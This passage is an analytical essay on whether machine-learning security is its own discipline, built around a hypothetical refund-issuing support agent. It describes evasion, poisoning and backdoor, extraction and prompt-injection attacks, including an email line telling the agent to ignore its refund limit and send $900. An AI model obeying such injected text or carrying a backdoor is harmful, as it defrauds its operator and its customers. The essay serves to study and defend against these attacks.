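# Is machine-learning security a new discipline or an extension of classical security engineering?

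## What machine-learning security products protect and what classical security already offers

Machine-learning security is the protection of machine-learning systems from attack. Attackers try to make these systems give wrong answers, copy them, learn what data went into them, or make them do things their owners would forbid. Companies now sell products to counter these attacks, such as scanners for model files, filters for chatbot inputs and outputs, and tools that limit what an AI agent may do. The broader field of computer security is several decades older and has its own methods for deciding what to protect and how. Practitioners disagree about how well those methods apply to machine learning. Some think machine-learning systems violate the methods' basic assumptions and need a separate discipline. Others see them as software that has new assets and constraints but can be secured with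 known principles.

### A support agent, from training to refund

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a developer repeatedly runs it on example data, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. No programmer writes the resulting rules. The developer then deploys the model, which means giving it new inputs and using its outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks by these two stages. The division matters in practice because attackers need access to quite different things at each stage.

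Suppose a company sells kitchen appliances online and uses an AI system to answer its customer email. The system reads each message, looks up the order and can issue a refund. It uses a large language model (LLM), a model trained to predict the next piece of text. Another firm trained the LLM, first on a huge quantity of text from the internet, then on a smaller set of example answers written by people, and finally by rewarding the kinds of output that human raters preferred. The appliance company rents access to the LLM and perhaps trains it a little further on its own old support tickets. Vassilev and colleagues note that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application.

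When an email arrives, an ordinary program assembles one long text. It contains the company's standing instructions, called the system prompt (be polite, refund up to $100, never discuss other customers), the email itself, the order record, and maybe a page that a search step fetched from the product manual. The LLM continues this text. If the continuation includes a request in an agreed format, say for a $60 refund on an order, the program calls the payment system, adds the payment system's response to the text and runs the LLM again. This loop makes the system an agent, meaning that a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, files or a command line.

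The LLM only produces text. Ordinary software acts on that text and moves the money, using credentials the company gave it. So the damage a misled agent can do depends heavily on decisions unrelated to machine learning, such as which account the agent uses and what that account can access.

The company also runs a second, simpler model, an image classifier. Customers who claim a refund for damage attach a photograph, and the classifier labels the appliance "damaged" or "intact".

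### How people attack such a system

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. A customer with an undamaged kettle could alter the pixels of its photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, until the classifier labels it "damaged". Attackers can do this using only the model's outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

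Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the resulting model behaves. If the company retrains its LLM on past tickets, a fraudster could file many tickets that pair an odd phrase with an approved refund, hoping to create a backdoor, where the phrase later triggers an approval. Poisoning can also happen much earlier. Publishers of large training sets sometimes distribute only a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content.

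Model theft, or model extraction, means sending a model many queries and using the answers to work out its design and weights, or to build a substitute that performs about as well. The thief may want the model for its own sake. Often, though, the substitute is a step towards another attack, since someone who holds a close copy of the damage classifier can practise on it in private. (Breaking into a server and copying the weights is theft too, of the ordinary kind.)

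Prompt injection places instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker. The email to the support agent might contain a line telling it to disregard the refund limit and send $900. In an indirect prompt injection, the line comes from another source, such as a web page or attached document that the agent opens while helping an innocent customer. Prompt injection works because the LLM receives instructions and data in a single stream of text.

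The last family is tampered model files. Companies download models that strangers publish, and these files can hide code that runs when someone loads them. They can also contain weights that a malicious supplier has trained to misbehave on a trigger. The hidden code is malware in an unusual file format. The poisoned weights are a harder problem because there may be no suspicious code to find, and Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which such backdoors survived both further training by the customer and additional safety training. They conclude that traditional file scanning catches some supply-chain problems, but poisoned weights need new methods.

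An attacker can still guess a password to the payment system or bribe an employee, and NIST's taxonomy leaves such attacks to traditional cybersecurity. According to an introduction for practitioners from the technical publisher O'Reilly, encryption in transit, password protection and physical security apply to machine learning as they do elsewhere. It recommends paying particular attention wherever data or models enter or leave the company's environment, for instance when an engineer downloads pretrained weights, sets up automatic retraining or opens a model to outside queries.

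### What the products do

An ML security product is a commercial or open-source tool whose stated purpose is to protect machine-learning systems. The main kinds differ mostly in where they are deployed.

A model scanner checks a model before it is used. When the appliance company downloads its damage classifier from a public repository, the scanner inspects the file for hidden code and other signs of tampering. Cisco, which sells such tools, compares them to software composition analysis, the established practice of listing a program's open-source components and checking each one for known vulnerabilities.

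A guardrail is a filter, often itself a model, that checks what goes into or comes out of another model while the agent runs. One might check each customer email for injected instructions before the LLM receives it, while another checks the draft reply for card numbers. The classical counterparts are the web application firewall, which blocks malicious requests to a website, and data loss prevention, which stops sensitive data leaving a company. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can also target guardrails that are models, and that such a guardrail may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

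An AI gateway is a server through which a company routes the traffic between its agents and the models they call. It authenticates callers, spreads load across models, limits usage and keeps logs. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure the AI Gateway* warns that when agents connect to models directly, each development team makes its own security decisions and nobody has a central audit trail. The gateway is also a convenient place to put guardrails. InfoQ's *Azure API Management Ships Unified Model API and MCP Content Safety* (2026) reports that Microsoft has extended its gateway's content checks from LLM traffic to agents' tool calls and messages between agents. In the appliance company, these checks would cover the refund request as well as the email. Microsoft describes the AI gateway as an extension of the gateway it already offered for ordinary programming interfaces, not as a separate product.

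Posture management tools build an inventory of a company's AI applications, including the models, data and other components in each, and recommend fixes. Microsoft's version, described in *AI security posture management*, also analyses attack paths, which are chains of weaknesses that an intruder could follow from one system to the next. At the appliance company, such a tool might find a forgotten test copy of the support agent that is still connected to the live customer database.

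Automated attack testing, also sold as red teaming, sends a system large numbers of hostile inputs and records which ones succeed. Garak and PyRIT are open-source tools for this. A company would run the tests before launch and again whenever it changes the model or the system prompt. The close counterpart in classical security is dynamic testing, which probes a running program from outside as an attacker would.

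Finally, agent identity and permission tools give an agent its own account. The support agent uses its own credentials for the payment system instead of an employee's login, so the company can see what it did and limit or revoke its access. Microsoft's training course *Implement security for AI* teaches these tools alongside data posture management, runtime protection and the gateway, all within a single vendor's product range.

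The boundaries between these kinds of product are loose, and their names are not yet standard. The *Solutions Reference Guide (Q2–Q3 2025)*, from a project of the software-security organisation OWASP, lists "LLM firewalls" and "guardrails" under separate headings, but Cisco says its AI firewalls effectively serve as guardrails.

Many products labeled "AI security" use AI to protect something else. A network monitor with a chatbot for sorting alerts protects the network, and a spam filter protects the inbox. Whether a product counts as ML security depends on the asset it defends. A product that defends laptops, ordinary code or email accounts does not count, however much machine learning it contains. It may still need an ML security product to protect it, since a spam filter that relies on a trained model is itself a machine-learning system, and spammers have good reason to attack it.

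### The classical method, applied to the agent

Classical security engineering begins by identifying the assets worth protecting. For the appliance company, these are the money in the refund account, its customers' records, and the support service itself. The next step is to identify the threats, meaning who might attack and how. The obvious candidates are dishonest customers, organised fraudsters, a disgruntled employee, and anyone who might tamper with a model before the company downloads it.

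A policy states what the system must allow and forbid. In this example, the policy might be that the agent may refund an order once, to the card that paid for it, up to $100, and that anything larger needs a member of staff. A mechanism enforces the policy. The company has written the $100 limit into the system prompt, which tells the LLM the policy but doesn't enforce it if some input can make the LLM ignore it. A few lines of code in the payment service that reject any larger refund are a mechanism, because they work the same way whatever the email contains.

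Assurance, the last of these, means having grounds to believe that a mechanism does what its designers claim. An engineer can get it for the payment check by reading the code and testing amounts on either side of the limit. It is much less clear how to get it for a guardrail that is supposed to recognise every malicious email.

Security engineers usually classify harms as breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use, and credited the grouping to earlier specialists. The support agent can fail in all three ways. An injected instruction could make it forward one customer's order history to another person, which breaches confidentiality. A false refund compromises the integrity of the company's accounts,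 and poisoning a classifier compromises the integrity of the model itself. An attacker could reduce availability by planting text saying that the LLM is not permitted to use the order-lookup tool, or that it must finish some endless task before it answers.

NIST's taxonomy uses nearly the same three headings for attacks on machine learning, then adds misuse as a fourth for generative systems. Misuse means getting around the owner's restrictions on a model's outputs. For example, a customer who gets the appliance company's support agent to write a phishing email hasn't stolen or broken anything. Misuse could be filed under integrity, since the system no longer behaves as its owner intended, but Vassilev and colleagues evidently thought it deserved its own category.

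Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is better known for its eight design principles. They offered these to make flaws fewer and less serious, because they had no method for building a large system without any. They pointed out that security is a negative requirement, so proving that nobody can misuse a system requires anticipating every threat. In penetration exercises at the time, testers had broken into all of the many general-purpose systems they tried.

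| Principle | What it asks for | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Protection small and simple enough to inspect line by line | One short refund check in the payment service |
| Fail-safe defaults | No access unless someone has granted it | The agent starts with no tools, and staff add them one at a time |
| Complete mediation | A check on every access to every object | The payment service checks the tenth refund as it checked the first |
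| Open design | No reliance on attackers' ignorance of the design | The limit holds even after a customer extracts the system prompt |
| Separation of privilege | Two keys where one would be too few | A refund over $100 also needs an employee's approval |
| Least privilege | Only the permissions that the task requires | The agent can refund existing orders but cannot pay new recipients |
| Least common mechanism | As little shared machinery between users as possible | Each customer's conversation has its own memory |
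| Psychological acceptability | Protection that people find easy to use correctly | Staff get few approval requests, with the reason in plain view |

Nothing in the right-hand column requires knowledge of how an LLM works. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*. They take least privilege, complete mediation and psychological acceptability from the 1975 list and add defence in depth, the later idea of layering protections so that one failure is not fatal. In their example, an AI travel agent searches for flights with a compromised tool, whose reply includes an instruction to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker. In their proposed design, a long-lived agent keeps the user's personal data and never communicates with outside services. It hands each task to a temporary agent that gets only the data the task needs, works behind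 a filter that checks every message in and out, and is shut down when the task ends. For the appliance company, this would mean a fresh agent for each email, holding only one customer's order.

The table may not reflect normal practice. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security work, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". A company that adds an agent to its payment system may well discover that the system did not check every request even before the agent was added. That would be a gap in its classical security, which the agent makes easier to exploit.

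Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed two principles from physical security that they thought applied imperfectly to computers. The first, work factor, compares the effort needed to defeat a mechanism with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities, which would take a long time to type by hand, but a machine making a million guesses a second can try them all in under half a second. They doubted that the idea would help much in general, because repeated attempts don't defeat a correctly built access check, and an attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or find a mistake in the code. Machine-learning models seem closer to the password, since an attacker can often find an input that works after enough attempts, and researchers routinely count how many it took. The second principle, compromise recording, is to keep reliable evidence that a breach has happened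 instead of preventing it. This suits refunds fairly well, because a company that spots a false one quickly may recover the money.

### Early history of the research field

Academic research on attacking machine learning began long before there were products to protect it. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion attacks to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but practical research started with email. In 2004 two groups, Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek, showed that spammers could defeat filters built on linear classifiers. These simple models add up a score from the features of a message, so a spammer who learns which features count in a message's favour can add more of them.

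Poisoning attacks followed soon after. In 2006 Perdisci and colleagues fed fake network traffic to a system that learned to recognise computer worms, which caused it to produce misleading signatures. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked spam filters by sending spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. Filters trained on those messages blocked so much real mail that they were of little use. The targets in these early papers were all security tools. People had started using machine learning to defend other systems, and researchers asked how attackers would respond.

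The field grew quickly once researchers turned to images. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues found an efficient way to construct evasive inputs. Training uses calculus to find changes to a model's weights that reduce its error. Their attacks keep the weights fixed and use the same calculus to find changes to the input that make the model err. Against deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition, these changes could be too small for a person to see. Later researchers carried out the attack with physical objects, using printed spectacle frames to fool face recognition and stickers to make a classifier misread road signs. In 2017 Gu and colleagues demonstrated the first backdoor in an image classifier by adding a small patch to some of the training pictures.

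Between 2021 and July 2024 alone, the literature grew by more than 11,000 preprints. Researchers also moved away from the vocabulary of classical security. They usually say "privacy" where a security engineer would say "confidentiality", and they apply it to the secrecy of a model's weights as well as to personal data in its training set.

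## What would count as a new discipline, and who holds which view

People use the word "discipline" for anything from a university department to a category of product, so part of the disagreement about ML security is about the word itself. *What are Academic Disciplines?* (Krishnan, 2009) lists six characteristics of a discipline: an object of research, specialist knowledge about that object, theories that organise the knowledge, a technical language, its own research methods, and institutions such as university departments and professional associations. Some recognised disciplines lack one or two of these. English literature, for example, has no unifying method and no stable object of research.

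Hammarfelt, in an entry on disciplines for the International Society for Knowledge Organization, gives priority to institutions, distinguishing a discipline from a topic by its control over degrees, publications and a labour market. Founding a discipline is a well-known way for a profession to raise its status. Psychologists took over areas such as personality and motivation before contributing much to them, because absorbing them was easier institutionally than intellectually. Security vendors and training companies could do the same with a new label, so courses and job titles are weak evidence that a subject needs them.

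Five criteria cover most of what would make ML security a new discipline: its own object of study, concepts, methods, standards of evidence, and training and institutions. Krishnan does not list standards of evidence separately, but they belong here because assurance is a step in the classical security engineering method.

ML security seems to be new by some of these criteria and old by others. Model weights are a new thing to steal or tamper with, but the main concepts (confidentiality, integrity, availability) come from classical security. Using calculus to construct a photograph that evades detection by a model is a new method. Standards of evidence are unsettled. Fortune (2026) reported in April that practitioners had not agreed on what it would mean to measure whether an AI system is secure. The field's subject matter is also still changing. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026),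 a research agenda, "AI security" has grown well beyond the robustness of models to attack and now includes using AI for cyber defence and containing malicious agents.

Machine-learning security already has a separate community, whether or not it should, and its institutions have split to some extent from those of conventional security. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about red teams that attack AI systems and 69 about conventional red teams. None of the conventional teams had exploited an AI component. All of the AI teams had, but they did not report scanning the system or exploiting its ordinary software. The two groups mostly have separate conferences and tools.

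"Paradigm" is a stronger word. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn held that sciences grow steadily for long periods, broken by revolutions. Theories from different periods cannot be fully compared, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains. In its broadest sense, a paradigm is the network of theory, values and goals that guides scientists' daily work. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kuhn later called this network a "disciplinary matrix". A key part of it is the exemplars, the solved problems from which students learn the trade. In software security, a typical exemplar is a programming error found in the code and repaired with a small patch.

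Engineers who learned from such exemplars can properly describe attacks on machine learning in their own terms, which they could not do if this were a paradigm shift in this sense. For example, if an injected email makes the appliance company's support agent issue a false refund, a security engineer will recognise a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its privileges, though the engineer may not be able to fix it.

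"Extension" means keeping the classical sequence of assets, threats, policy, mechanism and assurance, and adding new entries at each step. It allows for new techniques and specialists. The extension view would be hard to defend if one of the steps could not be carried out, for example if nobody could enforce any useful policy on an agent, or show that the enforcement worked.

### Agencies and engineers who favour extension

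The plainest official statement of the extension view is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued jointly in May 2026. The agencies tell organisations to handle AI security within established frameworks "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline". They reason that AI systems run on software and hardware and communicate over networks, so they face many of the same threats as other IT, and proven principles such as defence in depth and access management should apply. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* treated this as the agencies' central message.

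"Many of the same threats" implies that some threats are different, and the agencies acknowledge that existing catalogues may miss some attacks unique to agents. They also write that security tools for agents have gaps, that the relevant standards are immature, and that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. For now, they would restrict agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A cautious classical engineer might recommend the same, but the restriction amounts to an admission that engineers cannot yet use the established frameworks to show that an agent is safe for a sensitive job. The guidance is perhaps best read as advice about who inside an organisation should be responsible, and it does not settle how much new method those people will need.

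One of the six agencies, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had taken a similar position in 2023. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring wrote for CISA that AI is "a type of software system" that does "fancy data processing". They wanted AI developers to catch up with other software developers by giving vulnerabilities public identifiers, listing models and data in the inventory of a product's components, and stopping model files from running untrusted code.

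Lai and Spring accept that some problems will remain after all this. They consider inputs that force a misclassification conceptually similar to inputs that slip past an ordinary validation check, but different in practice. They argue that these problems matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can also do so by breaking into the server. Someone with an undamaged kettle could alter the photograph, or could use an employee's stolen password to approve the claim. The argument is good advice for a company with unpatched servers, but it is weaker where attacking the model is easier, as with the support agent, which anyone can email.

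"AI is just software," Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said on a panel at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. According to Decipher's *AI Security 'Is a Software Problem'*, she added that many techniques from the past thirty years apply to it. The only specific support Decipher reports for this panel remark is that companies have long used machine learning inside their systems.

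EXIN, a company that certifies security staff, also supports the extension view. It writes that weights and training sets are new assets which most companies have yet to inventory, but that none of this requires "abandoning the discipline you already have". EXIN has a commercial interest in telling security staff that their existing knowledge still counts.

### Researchers and vendors who want something separate

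Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that adapting existing reporting processes to AI security is "doomed to fail". They want an independent third party to oversee reports of AI security incidents. Their reasons include the secrecy of models and data, and uncertainty about who owns a given flaw. They work at companies including IBM and Palo Alto Networks, at the German government's information security office, and at universities and non-profits.

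Bieringer and colleagues apply the phrase "doomed to fail" to the processes for reporting and sharing incidents and vulnerabilities, not to classical security as a whole. They use standard definitions of "weakness", "vulnerability" and "attack", and they sort attacks on models under confidentiality, integrity and availability. By the five criteria, they ask for new methods and a new institution but keep most of the old concepts.

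Cisco makes a broader claim. In Cisco's *Comparing AI Application Security to Traditional Cybersecurity*, a white paper from October 2025, the company writes that AI "upends many longstanding principles of cybersecurity" and calls for a "paradigm shift". It gives six differences between AI applications and traditional ones:

- The same input can produce different outputs.
- Attackers exploit new kinds of vulnerability.
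- The boundary between data and code blurs.
- Attackers' interest in AI is still taking shape.
- AI applications need purpose-built security measures.
- AI applications can act on their own.

The other items are supposed to establish the need for purpose-built measures, so that need can't also count as evidence. Cisco's explanation of the blurred boundary is mostly about training data ending up inside a model, where users may be able to access it. That is a real confidentiality problem, but it is different from an LLM treating data as instructions.

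Later in the same paper, Cisco concedes that AI "is still fundamentally software" and pairs each kind of protection with a traditional counterpart. These comparisons do not support the phrase "paradigm shift" in Kuhn's sense. The phrase also comes from a seller, and the paper ends by inviting readers to a demonstration of Cisco's product, Cisco AI Defense. Neither point makes the six differences false.

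A second Cisco document, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), defines AI security as a "discipline". Its definition builds on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and adds accountability as a separate component. But the International Organization for Standardization's general definition of security, which Bieringer and colleagues quote, already includes accountability.

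### Positions in between

Sinha and colleagues call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of the conventional kind. They accept that models fail in ways nobody predicted and that the reasons are often hard to find. They also describe the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from software and so needs its own centres for disclosing vulnerabilities and its own reward schemes for people who report them. They reply that attackers don't care which part of a system is AI and will attack whichever part is weakest. A team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, therefore fails to imitate a real attacker.

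This is a strong argument for testing the two together. It is less clearly an argument against a separate discipline, since people from different disciplines can work together, as surgeons and anaesthetists do.

Gary McGraw, a software security specialist who co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, seems to have changed position over the years. In The Parallax's *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)* (2019), McGraw said that twenty years of lessons from software security apply to machine learning. In March 2026, introducing a new run of podcasts in *Silver Bullet Security Podcast 154*, McGraw described flaws that "traditional software security can't touch". The two statements are compatible if old lessons help with part of the problem. The institute's *No Security Meter for AI*, from May 2026, suggests that McGraw now sees the gap in standards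 of evidence. The institute's newsletter announcing it, also titled *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), called AI benchmarks "fundamentally broken" and cited research in which eight prominent benchmarks for agents gave near-perfect scores to systems that had not completed a single task.

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, declines to choose. In Lee's *Everyone reading this works in a profession that didn’t exist in 1998*, the answer to whether AI security is a new field or an extension is "I don’t know, and neither does anyone else". Lee compares AI security today with computer security in 1997. It took 15 to 20 years after the internet became commercial for recognised security roles to form, and nobody in 1998 could have listed them in advance. This is a fair warning against settling the question by looking at present job titles. (The post also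 advertises a SANS conference on AI security.)

### A working test on four assets

*The AI Defense Matrix*, by Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, proposes a more concrete way to decide what is new. It is a table for companies that need to defend AI systems. Each row is a kind of asset, and the columns are the six functions in NIST's general cybersecurity framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An asset gets its own row only if defending it requires AI-specific considerations, processes or tools. If a generic approach works well, the asset belongs in an older table, the Cyber Defense Matrix. An earlier draft had a row for graphics processors and containers, but Zeltser and Yu later decided that these did not qualify on their own.

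A model server, the machine that loads a model and answers queries, passes their test, but securing one looks like a normal extension of classical security engineering. They point out that it requires knowledge of how the server loads models, where the files came from and how it isolates memory on graphics processors, and that generic hardening misses these risks. But a database server also has its own file formats and libraries, and learning them hasn't required a new discipline. In Zeltser and Yu's row for these platforms, two of the six cells, those for incident response and recovery, begin with the word "Generic". Flaws in this kind of software also enter the ordinary public catalogue of vulnerabilities. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by the security company Trend Micro, counted 2,130 AI-related entries in 2025, or 4.42% of the total.

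The weakest of the four cases is AI-generated code. Zeltser and Yu give it a row because a model may copy insecure patterns from its training data or call for a software package that doesn't exist, and an attacker could then publish a malicious package under that name. They say that generic code analysis misses some of these errors. But generated code is still ordinary code. A company that allows only approved packages is safe from the invented one, whether a person or a model made the mistake. The remedies Zeltser and Yu list are to block, revert or rewrite the change. The code is also not a machine-learning system, so protecting it falls outside ML security as such.

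Training data has a better claim to being new. Some of its defenses are familiar, including access control, records of where data came from, and clean backups. These stop an intruder from altering the appliance company's archive of support tickets, but they do little about a fraudster who files misleading tickets through the normal form, because he is allowed to use it. Each ticket may look harmless, and the damage comes from what the model learns from all of them together. Clean backups help only if the company knows when the poisoning began, and it still has to retrain the model afterward.

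Zeltser and Yu write that no traditional security tool addresses the model itself, which is too strong for some of what they put in this row. A company can encrypt model weights and restrict access to them as it would with any other file, and evaluating an outside model provider is much like evaluating any other supplier. The claim is much more plausible for the model's behaviour. Model extraction works through queries that the company allows, a file scanner may miss poisoned weights, and access control doesn't stop a harmful input from someone who is allowed to send inputs.

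The "AI-specific considerations" test is easy to meet, because almost any new technology requires some specific knowledge. A stricter test would ask whether an engineer who has learned the technology could then defend the asset by the classical method. Under that test, the model server and the generated code no longer qualify, while training data and the model still qualify for the part of their defence that concerns learned behaviour. Zeltser and Yu also took the columns of the matrix unchanged from the general framework, so they add assets to classical security but keep its list of jobs.

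### Three earlier claims of novelty

This question has come up several times in security. Software security was new around 2000, when McGraw co-wrote its first book. Its idea was that developers should build security into software while writing it. McGraw (2020), in *Expert Insights*, sets out seven practices, starting with code review and the analysis of design flaws. The field also developed its own standard of evidence. Schneier (2026), in *On AI Security*, reproduces a summary of the Berryville institute's report that describes how testers first attacked finished programs from outside, then read code and analysed designs, and eventually measured a company's whole development process.

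So software security acquired methods, evidence, specialists and an industry. It is now part of security, often under the name "application security", and McGraw himself describes machine learning as the latest technology wave to sweep over "the security discipline". Larger companies bought much of the industry. Of the firms listed in McGraw's biography, HP bought Fortify and Synopsys bought Cigital.

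Cloud computing, where a company rents computers from a provider instead of running its own, brought bolder claims. In 2009 Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, called it "a security nightmare" that "can't be handled in the traditional way", as CRN's *RSA* reported. Chambers also looked forward to selling "a lot of stuff" to tie it together. That May, *Cloud computing security* (Bradner, 2009) reviewed the new Cloud Security Alliance's first guidance, on 15 domains, and found "a pile of issues" with no sense of a whole. As late as 2013, *New Series*, a paper by the analyst Rich (2013) that the vendor CloudPassage had agreed to license, said that security had to adapt to the cloud "at a fundamental level".

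Others were unconvinced at the time. When the Cloud Security Alliance and Hewlett-Packard published seven top threats in 2010, IT Business Edge (2010) reported that the issues had little to do with anything specific to the cloud. An article from the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, which InfoQ republished, tried to separate the old from the new with four indicators. One counts a vulnerability as cloud-specific if the cloud makes an established control hard to use. This indicator identifies some real changes. For example, customers usually could not scan their provider's network for weaknesses because the provider couldn't tell a friendly scan from an attack. Another indicator includes any vulnerability that is common in leading cloud services, so the article classed database injection and weak passwords as cloud-specific, although both are much older than the cloud. A loose definition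 of "AI-specific" could similarly include vulnerabilities that are much older than AI systems.

Cloud security became a specialism within the wider security field, with its own controls and experts. The argument about cloud security has ended, but the Cloud Security Alliance remains and now publishes AI controls in 18 domains, which Zeltser and Yu map to their matrix.

Industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations, are probably the closest parallel to machine-learning security. Their operators usually care more about safety and uninterrupted operation than about secrecy. Equipment can stay in service for decades, often can't be stopped for a patch, and may use protocols that don't check who is sending a command. Engineers learned to put strict boundaries around devices they couldn't fix, and to rely on separate safety mechanisms if an attacker got through.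 The field now has dedicated specialists and its own set of international standards, IEC 62443. Institutionally, it has moved further towards being a separate discipline than cloud security has, but isolation and least privilege are still among its main tools.

In all three cases, people found something new, built methods for it and trained specialists, and the result stayed within security. This favours the extension view only slightly, because security is a loose enough category to include almost anything. *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (National Research Council, 2013) concluded that cybersecurity was already "too broad and diverse" to treat as a single occupation. It is more useful to ask whether the classical method fails when engineers apply it to machine learning.

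### The argument in five premises

The people who favour a separate discipline tend to make parts of a case. Assembled in its strongest form, it runs as follows.

1. A model learns its flaws from data, so there is no faulty line of code to patch.
2. An LLM receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and nobody can make it separate them reliably.
3. Nobody can give proper assurance for the defences. A guardrail stops some share of attacks, and an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it, can look for the rest.
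4. Containing the model by classical means, such as limits on what its outputs can do, is not enough. It leaves too much harm possible or makes the system useless.
5. Attackers really use ML-specific routes, and do not simply rely on stolen passwords and unpatched servers.

From these, the argument concludes that ML security needs concepts, methods and specialists that classical security lacks.

The claims about patching, separation and assurance all concern the model itself. Someone who holds the extension view can accept all of them and reply that engineers have always built secure systems from unreliable parts. The appliance company's payment service will reject a $900 refund however badly the LLM behaves. The case for a new discipline therefore depends heavily on the premise about containment, and the documents from Cisco and from Bieringer and colleagues contain little argument for it.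 The premise looks weakest for a task like refunds, where a few lines of code can express the policy, and stronger for an agent that has to read a stranger's document and then act on it with wide discretion, because it is hard to write down in advance which actions are legitimate.

The premise about real attackers concerns whether ML security matters in practice. If attackers hardly ever used these routes, ML security would be mainly a research topic, with little claim on a security team's budget, even if the other four premises were true. Cisco reports that 86% of companies deploying AI had an AI security incident within twelve months, but its examples include attacks on AI infrastructure, many of which may have been ordinary break-ins.

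Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if problems that classical methods don't solve require a new discipline. Sinha and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they do. Classical security engineers already deal with flaws that nobody can patch. Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, has no general fix, yet it didn't lead to a separate discipline. The protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. In both cases, defenders block known attacks, make new ones harder and add further layers of protection.

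Those who see machine-learning security as a separate discipline can answer that these cases are exceptions. An engineer may go years without thinking about Spectre, but every machine-learning model has flaws of this kind. If engineers have to deal with such flaws every day, perhaps they should train for them from the start, with different exemplars and different expectations about what a defence can achieve. That would be a difference of degree more than of kind, though, and the control-system specialists show that such training can develop within security.

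An unsolved problem isn't enough to establish a new discipline, because a discipline consists partly of methods that work. If nobody can provide assurance for a guardrail, ML security specialists can't either. Supporters of a separate discipline therefore have to show that specialists can do something useful that a well-informed security engineer could not.

Supporters of the extension view need to say what would count against it, because if they call every new technique an extension, no evidence could. A change in the standard of evidence is a reasonable test. The $100 limit holds for every email, but the best available evidence for a guardrail may be its success rate against the attacks that testers happened to try. If security engineers had to accept such rates as sufficient grounds for deploying a critical system, with no enforceable limit to fall back on, they would be working with a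 different idea of what it means to show that something is secure.

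## Whether a model's flaws are vulnerabilities that can be recorded and repaired

The case for a new discipline starts from the claim that a model learns its flaws from data, so there is no faulty line of code to patch. Security engineers have fairly settled terms for flaws, and Bieringer and colleagues reuse them for AI. A weakness is a type of bug or fault, such as failing to check an input's length, that can cause a security error. A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular system that somebody could exploit. An attack carries out a specific threat. An incident is an event that actually or potentially jeopardises a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

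Two public catalogues follow this division. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbers each publicly disclosed vulnerability so that vendors and customers can refer to the same one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an exploitable instance of one or more weaknesses, and also as any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a security policy, even an "implicit" one. Neither definition mentions code. Carnegie Mellon University's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) lists design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment as possible causes, alongside software defects. So a learned flaw can be a vulnerability. It can be one even without a patch, because the CVE Program tells the organisations that issue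 numbers to assign them whether or not a fix exists.

Still, a security team's usual routine of scanning, patching and checking suits a narrower kind of flaw, which has four marks:

1. It breaks a specification, so someone can point to what the program should have done.
2. It has a findable place, such as a function or a setting.
3. Other people can reproduce it.
4. Its owner can fix it without losing behaviour that people want.

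A flaw could meet the CVE definition and lack several of these. Its number would then identify it without helping anyone remove it.

### Five flaws compared

TensorFlow is an open-source library for building and running models. One of its flaws, CVE-2023-25661, allows an invalid input to a function to crash the program, so an attacker who can supply that input could take a service offline. The developers fixed it in version 2.11.1. This flaw has all four marks, and companies could install the update without changing their models.

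A tampered model file that runs code when someone loads it is nearly as ordinary. Many such files use "pickle", a Python format that can carry commands as well as data. Under the CVE rules, general-purpose malicious code is never a vulnerability, though a product that someone has modified to be malicious may count as one. It is more useful to look for the vulnerability in the software that loads the file and runs its commands. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes this point, and adds that converting the model to a safe format, which can leave the weights unchanged, removes the risk.

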